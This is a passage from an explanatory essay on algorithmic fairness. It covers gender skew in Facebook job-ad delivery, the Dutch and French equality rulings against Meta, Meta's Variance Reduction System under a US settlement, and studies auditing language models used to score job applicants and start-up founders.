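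The people a system affects know most about the harm it does and have the most at stake. They also disagree with one another, and many have a direct interest in the result, so loan applicants, for example, would probably vote to approve most of the loans.

### How predicted interest can divide an audience

Nearly all of these candidates have played some part in a dispute over advertisements on Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show job advertisements in France, the Netherlands and other countries. According to its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), the group specified only that the audience for the French and Dutch tests be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. Facebook makes every advertiser choose a campaign objective, and Global Witness chose one that showed the advertisements to the users Facebook predicted were most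 likely to click. Napolitano reports that in France an advertisement for preschool teachers was shown to women 93 per cent of the time, and one for mechanics 6 per cent of the time.

Whenever Facebook has space to show someone an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

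The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Meta, Facebook's owner, bases the prediction on behaviour such as clicking on advertisements, engaging with pages and installing apps (Meta, 2023).

Leaving quality scores aside, suppose a garage bids €1 per click and doesn't ask to reach men in particular. If the model predicts that 3 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women would click, the advertisement is worth 3 cents in an auction for a man's attention and 2 cents for a woman's. If the best rival advertisement is equally likely to be worth anything from 1.5 to 3.5 cents, the garage wins 75 per cent of the auctions for men and 25 per cent of those for women. Men are one and a half times as likely to click but see the advertisement three times as often.

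This explanation of the French figures is an inference. Global Witness could observe who saw its advertisements, but not the predicted click rates or the rival bids. Competition can also skew an audience, for example if other advertisers pay more to reach women. But that would tend to reduce women's share of the audience for both jobs, so it can't explain why one advertisement went almost entirely to women. Differences in predicted interest are therefore the likelier cause.

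Nobody outside Meta knows whether the predictions were accurate. If women do click less often on advertisements for mechanics, the click records are sound and any fault lies in the objective. If the model learned from years in which few women saw such advertisements, the records lack the clicks that women who weren't shown them might have made, which would be another case of selective labels. The tests also don't show how many people missed a job they would have taken.

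### The Dutch and French decisions

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which manages Facebook advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The institute didn't need to establish how the algorithm worked. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, report in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in …* that it found Global Witness's research created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. It also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found.

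This amounts to a power to demand reasons, and it puts the burden on the party that can see inside the model. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta acknowledged that data on gender could be part of the algorithm. The institute said Meta had to revise the algorithm. Its decisions aren't legally binding, but judges would have to consider its findings if the complainants went to court.

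The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its delivery of job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

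The French body's powers fall just short of a veto. Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) explains that the body can obtain information from private companies and publish recommendations. If a company ignores a recommendation, the body can order it to act by a deadline, and if the company still doesn't act, the body can publish a special report that names it. But the body's decisions don't bind anyone, so it relies on publicity to back its orders. Napolitano, writing in December 2026, mentions no later ruling in either country.

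Meta told the French body that it simply uses algorithms to try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand would rather advertise in a sports magazine than a gardening one. The comparison has some merit, since a garage gains little by paying to reach people who don't want to repair cars. But a sports brand picks its own magazine, whereas these advertisements were open to all adults and Facebook narrowed the audience. And while a gardener who likes sport can also buy the sports magazine, a woman who would like to be a mechanic can't ask for an advertisement she doesn't know exists.

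Legislators had already prohibited sex discrimination in services of this kind, and the two bodies applied that rule to the results, so neither had to decide that maximising clicks is a bad goal. Their mandate is therefore sound, but it wouldn't cover an objective whose victims share no protected characteristic.

### The limit that Meta accepted in the United States

The US Justice Department sued Meta over the delivery of housing advertisements, and in a 2022 settlement Meta agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Meta still runs its auction on total value, but it must keep the mix of people who see most housing advertisements close to the mix of people who could have seen them.

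The system compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the advertising views that the possible audience received on Meta's services in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of the views of this particular advertisement. Then

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Variance is the fraction of views that would have to move between groups to make the ratios match. If half the eligible audience for the French mechanic advertisement was female, its variance by sex was ½ × (0.44 + 0.44), or 44 per cent. Among American housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, 91.7 per cent must have a variance by sex of at most 10 per cent. For race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes, 81 per cent must meet the same limit.

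When an audience drifts too far, the system raises some bids and lowers others. In the garage example, multiplying the bid by 1.25 for women and by 0.83 for men would make the advertisement worth 2.5 cents for everybody, and it would win half the auctions for each sex. It would get as many views as before but about 9 per cent fewer clicks, because some views would move to people who are less likely to click. Meta's system must do this indirectly, because it receives a numerical summary of each user and not the user's sex or race.

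In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside. They ran each advertisement twice, once with a housing label, which switches the system on, and once without. They tested six advertisements, including ones for a hair product, golf and a university, on three audiences for race and three for sex, which made 36 pairs. With the system on, variance by race fell from above 10 per cent to below 10 per cent in all 18 race tests, and to below 5 per cent in 15 of them. Variance by sex was mostly low even without the system.

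The result is a little less impressive than it looks, because outsiders can't see the eligible ratio and the researchers had to estimate it. They averaged the audiences of the advertisements that ran with the system on, and those audiences were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The tests show that the system moves very different advertisements towards a common audience, but they don't show that this audience is the right one.

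Along with the improvement, switching the system on cut the number of people reached by an average of 9.82 per cent and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by an average of 12.02 per cent. Four of six tests with the hair-product advertisement showed levelling down, meaning that both of the groups compared saw less of the advertisement.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, without binding targets. Imana and colleagues checked this by giving the hair-product advertisement different labels.

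| Label | Share of views that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The system seems to do much less where no settlement requires it, though the evidence comes from only one advertisement and three audiences. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that a non-discriminatory system should cover all advertising for economic opportunities, including insurance, education and health care.

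The settlement's wording matters as much as the power behind it. It counts views rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would have no variance if the eligible audience had equal numbers of men and women. It also counts all advertisements equally, whatever their size. Using 32,867 political advertisements as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could meet the 81 per cent target for race while leaving out the largest campaigns, which account for 78.9 per cent of all views, though they don't show that Meta has done so.

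The consultancy Guidehouse checks compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. It has no access to Meta's internal data and receives no information on costs, so it can catch an arithmetic error but could not have discovered that the system reaches fewer people. It also has no say in whether views were the right thing to equalise.

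Imana and colleagues found that a simpler method generally reached more people of each race and sex than Meta's system did for the same money. They divided a $20 budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and ran a separate campaign for each. This method uses race openly, which might raise the legal concerns that led Upstart's investigators to avoid such methods. Still, the result suggests that much of the loss to advertisers and users came from how Meta chose to meet the government's limit on its objective, not from the limit itself.

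### When the people affected take part

Women's organisations in France and the Netherlands helped bring the Facebook complaints but had no part in choosing the objective. A few researchers have tried giving people a direct say in that choice.

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked members of the public to compare the predictions of pairs of algorithms and say which was more discriminatory. They chose each new pair based on the participant's earlier answers, to work out which fairness criterion best matched that person's judgements. Demographic parity matched best in both scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer, even after the researchers explained the more complicated alternatives. This is evidence about public opinion, and it conflicts with the view of many researchers, who reject demographic parity. But the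 participants were not the people such systems judge, and their answers didn't change any system.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) went further. The researchers worked with an American charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that need it. Each donation could go to several organisations, and the nearest may not be the neediest. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a model of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For every donation, each person's model ranked the recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings as votes.

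Here participation did change the algorithm, because the participants' priorities were its objective. The researchers report that this improved both the distribution of food and people's sense that the process was fair. Participation also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. But the participants had to decide how much each group's votes should count, and they gave the charity's staff the largest share. The charity had also invited them to take part, and none of them wanted it to stop delivering food.

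Amsterdam's Participation Council, by contrast, got age removed from Smart Check but couldn't stop the project. People seem to have more influence over how a system pursues its goal than over whether an organisation pursues it, although two cases can't establish a pattern.

Individual choice would avoid the need for a vote. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit advertisements but keep them for other ads. A woman who wanted to see vacancies for mechanics could then stop Facebook from predicting that she isn't interested in them. She would have to find the setting first, and Meta would still choose the default for users who never look for it.

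## Whether the choice still makes sense when a general-purpose language model decides

Facebook chose the target for its advertising system and collected the click records that train it. An employer can now rank job applicants without doing either. It gives a general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, a job description, the applicants' CVs and a few sentences of instructions asking for a score out of 100 for each applicant. The employer has no training set of past hiring decisions for a data auditor to examine, and it never chose a loss function.

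The data and the objective still exist, but the company that trained the model controls most of both.

### Who holds each part

A provider such as OpenAI or Google begins by training the model on an enormous amount of text, a stage known as pretraining. The model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and each prediction has a loss of

loss = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if *p* is 0.5 and 4.61 if *p* is 0.01. Nothing in this formula concerns jobs or investments, but a model that learns from thousands of articles about successful Harvard graduates may come to link Harvard with success. In later training, people or other models compare the model's answers, and the provider adjusts it to give more answers of the kind they prefer. Those judgements do the work of labels.

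Some providers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, rank the company's own requirements above the instructions of a business that uses the model. An employer's prompt therefore sets only part of the objective, and the provider has already set the rest.

| Part | Who chooses it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Provider | Provider; the public gets a summary in the EU |
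| Judgements used in later training | Provider and its raters | Mostly the provider |
| Training aims | Provider | Provider; EU regulators on request |
| Rules for behaviour | Provider | Everyone, if the provider publishes them |
| Prompt or scoring rubric | Deployer | Deployer |
| Scores | Nobody directly | Deployer, and anyone who sends the model test CVs |

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, providers name the large public datasets they used and the top 10 per cent of the websites they scraped, measured by the amount of content. They also say whether they used licensed data, their users' data or text that other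 models generated. Providers must also give companies that build on the model some information about the type and origin of the data. Regulators can ask what the model is designed to optimise for.

The public summary is meant to help copyright holders, among others, enforce their rights. It is far less useful than a datasheet to someone reviewing a hiring tool. An employer might learn from it that the provider scraped a business news site, but not how that site describes women who run companies or how raters judged answers about them.

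The training data and objective are still worth reviewing for anyone with access to them. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the field for patching finished models instead of finding out how training produced a fault. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model. Biderman and colleagues would rather watch for such a bias during training and rebalance the data if it appears, which only the provider can do.

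### A start-up test that went out of date

The deployer can still run an outcome audit, but the provider may change the model afterwards. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long such an audit remains valid. Models from five providers decided whether and how much to invest in a start-up. The founders differed only in their names, which signalled gender and one of six origins, and in their universities. Half had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest less famous universities in the same three countries. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to the models.

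In all 16 runs on the same pitch, founders from elite universities got more money on average, and so did women. Facchini doesn't call the university premium unfair, since a degree might predict success. As Facchini describes it, the prompt contained the pitch, the founder's profile and rules for formatting and rounding the answer. If it had no instruction about how much a university should count, that part of the objective came from the model, and a fund using this prompt would never have decided it.

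Of the four models from the first round, only a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. The second round used exactly the same prompts. The elite premium had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder. Founders with French names no longer received more than those with White American names.

Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). No single change passed a stricter test that allowed for the small number of names (36) and the number of comparisons. The 2025 records don't show which model answered, so the study can't establish why the pattern changed. It is good evidence that an auditor's figures may stop being accurate within a year, but weaker evidence about any particular group.

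The other three providers had retired or withdrawn their 2025 models. The models that replaced them also favoured elite founders, though not always in the same way, and DeepSeek's changed most.

| Advantage of elite founders | DeepSeek-V3.1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who got funding | 6.8 points | 33.5 points |
| Average amount, among those funded | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Average amount, counting refusals as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

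With the new model, the share of elite founders who got funding rose from about 62 to 91 per cent, while the share for other founders barely changed. A fund that checked only how much money successful founders received would still have concluded that the new model was fairer.

Facchini also read the providers' contracts and documentation. The stated notice before retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and none of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model when their policies said six. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to a newer one. It announced the change in a changelog, but customers who kept using the old name would not have learned of it from the model's answers. New York's hiring law, by contrast, lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year.

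One of Facchini's remedies is to audit a provider's successive models as a class, because the elite premium persisted in every replacement. That may not work for other biases, because their direction can differ between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models as CV screeners. GPT-3.5, the only one from 2023, called back White applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black ones. The later models showed either no significant gap or one that favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points.

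### What happens when the prompt changes

If the prompt is part of the objective, changing it should change the results, and it does, though often not as the deployer intended. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias with a simple hiring prompt that told models not to discriminate. They then kept the anti-discrimination instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written justifications sounded neutral, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

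Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by finding the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender and neutralising them. This requires access to the model's internals, which an employer doesn't have if it uses the model through a provider's website or programming interface.

Assigning the model a more careful role doesn't reliably help either. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five mostly older models estimated salaries from male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. Each model played both a recruiter working under time pressure without training on bias and a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1 to 2.8 per cent. The expert role narrowed the gap in some models and widened it in others. Part of the gap came from wording, because the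 researchers described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that asking models to explain their choices may also amplify bias.

These results seem to support giving up on examining the objective. If nobody can predict how a sentence in a prompt will affect the scores, a deployer might as well test the scores and ignore the wording.

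### A rubric as an objective

That conclusion applies better to a vague prompt than to a scoring rubric. With a rubric, the employer lists criteria, the model rates each applicant on them, and ordinary code combines the ratings using weights the employer chose. For example, an employer might weight skills at 50 per cent, experience at 30 per cent and education at 20 per cent.

| | Skills | Experience | Education | Weighted score |
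|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 80 | 80 | 40 | 72.0 |
| Applicant B | 75 | 70 | 100 | 78.5 |

B wins because of the education score. If the employer drops education and keeps the other two weights in proportion, A wins by 80 to 73.1. A reviewer can see the choice to count education, ask the employer to defend it and work out whom it affects without knowing anything about the provider's training data. The master's programme faced the same question over its economics degrees.

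Some organisations already work this way. *DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson et al., 2026) describes a tool at a British investment fund in which a language model reads a start-up's pitch, cites evidence and rates each category. Code then combines and caps the ratings, which it can lower but never raise. On 243 past investments, the tool was slightly better than an unconstrained model at identifying those the fund later wrote off (AUC 0.71 against 0.68).

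A clear rubric doesn't guarantee good ratings. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, rate 572 CVs on seven criteria, then used a fixed formula to turn the ratings into a score. Adding a name, or a line stating the applicant's gender, ethnicity or region, had no statistically significant effect on either model's scores or rankings. But when the researchers repeated the test on unchanged CVs, about 30 per cent of the places on GPT-6 Luna's shortlists went to different applicants, as did 18 per cent of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's. They warn that so much noise could hide a real bias. In a separate set of CVs with recorded judgements of who was suitable, both models ranked a suitable applicant above an unsuitable one only about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

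Ul Haq and colleagues didn't run the models without the rubric, so their study can't show that the rubric kept the group differences small. Isley and colleagues made such a comparison in their admissions experiment, where rubric ratings removed nearly all of the gender bias that the full text had allowed. But the weights in that experiment came from training on past scores, not from the admissions staff.

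The answer format also affects a model's assessments. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared six ways of asking four models to assess 210 CVs. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. When a model had to choose between two CVs, its choice depended partly on which came first. The researchers found little or no bias linked to names, and they argue that audits should examine the model together with the rules, prompt and answer format.

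### What each review misses

Most of these experiments change the name on a CV and leave the qualifications alone. They are practical because the deployer doesn't need to know who would have done the job well, but they can miss some kinds of bias. Suppose a rubric gives points for unbroken employment. The male and female versions of a CV contain the same career break, so they lose the same points and the test shows no bias. In the real applicant pool, the rule could exclude many women who had stopped work to care for children. A reviewer would notice the problem by reading the rubric. Comparing selection rates among real applicants could also reveal the disparity, but only after the employer had turned people away.

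Reading the rubric has the opposite weakness. It can't show that a model gives lower ratings for "leadership" when the name is a woman's, or that a famous university raises the rating for skills. Only a test of the scores can reveal these effects. The deployer should also run that test separately on each kind of decision, as the Stanford study of hiring software did. In Facchini's final round, which used six different pitches, most models' elite premium varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 depending on the business the founder was proposing.

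A deployer without a rubric can still estimate the objective it is using. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) varied the features of invented freelancers and projects one combination at a time to estimate how much weight Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave each feature. Kasy and Abebe similarly infer from a lender's decisions whose gains the lender values. But the deployer would learn its own hiring policy only after adopting it, and the weights could change with the next version of the model.

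Deployers who use a general-purpose language model to screen applicants can audit almost none of its training data and have no say over the provider's part of the objective. They can still write the part that defines a good applicant and have it reviewed, so they aren't limited to auditing outcomes. If they leave that definition to the model, a reviewer can only infer it by testing the model's decisions.

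Repeating the tests can be cheap. Ul Haq and colleagues spent $23 on all their calls to GPT-6 Luna and $291 on those to GPT-6.1 Sol. Facchini advises deployers to use a fixed version where the provider offers one, record which model answered each request, keep the exact prompt, and test again whenever the provider announces a change. An employer can control when the model changes by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has released, on its own computers. The employer still can't audit the pretraining text unless the developer has released that too.
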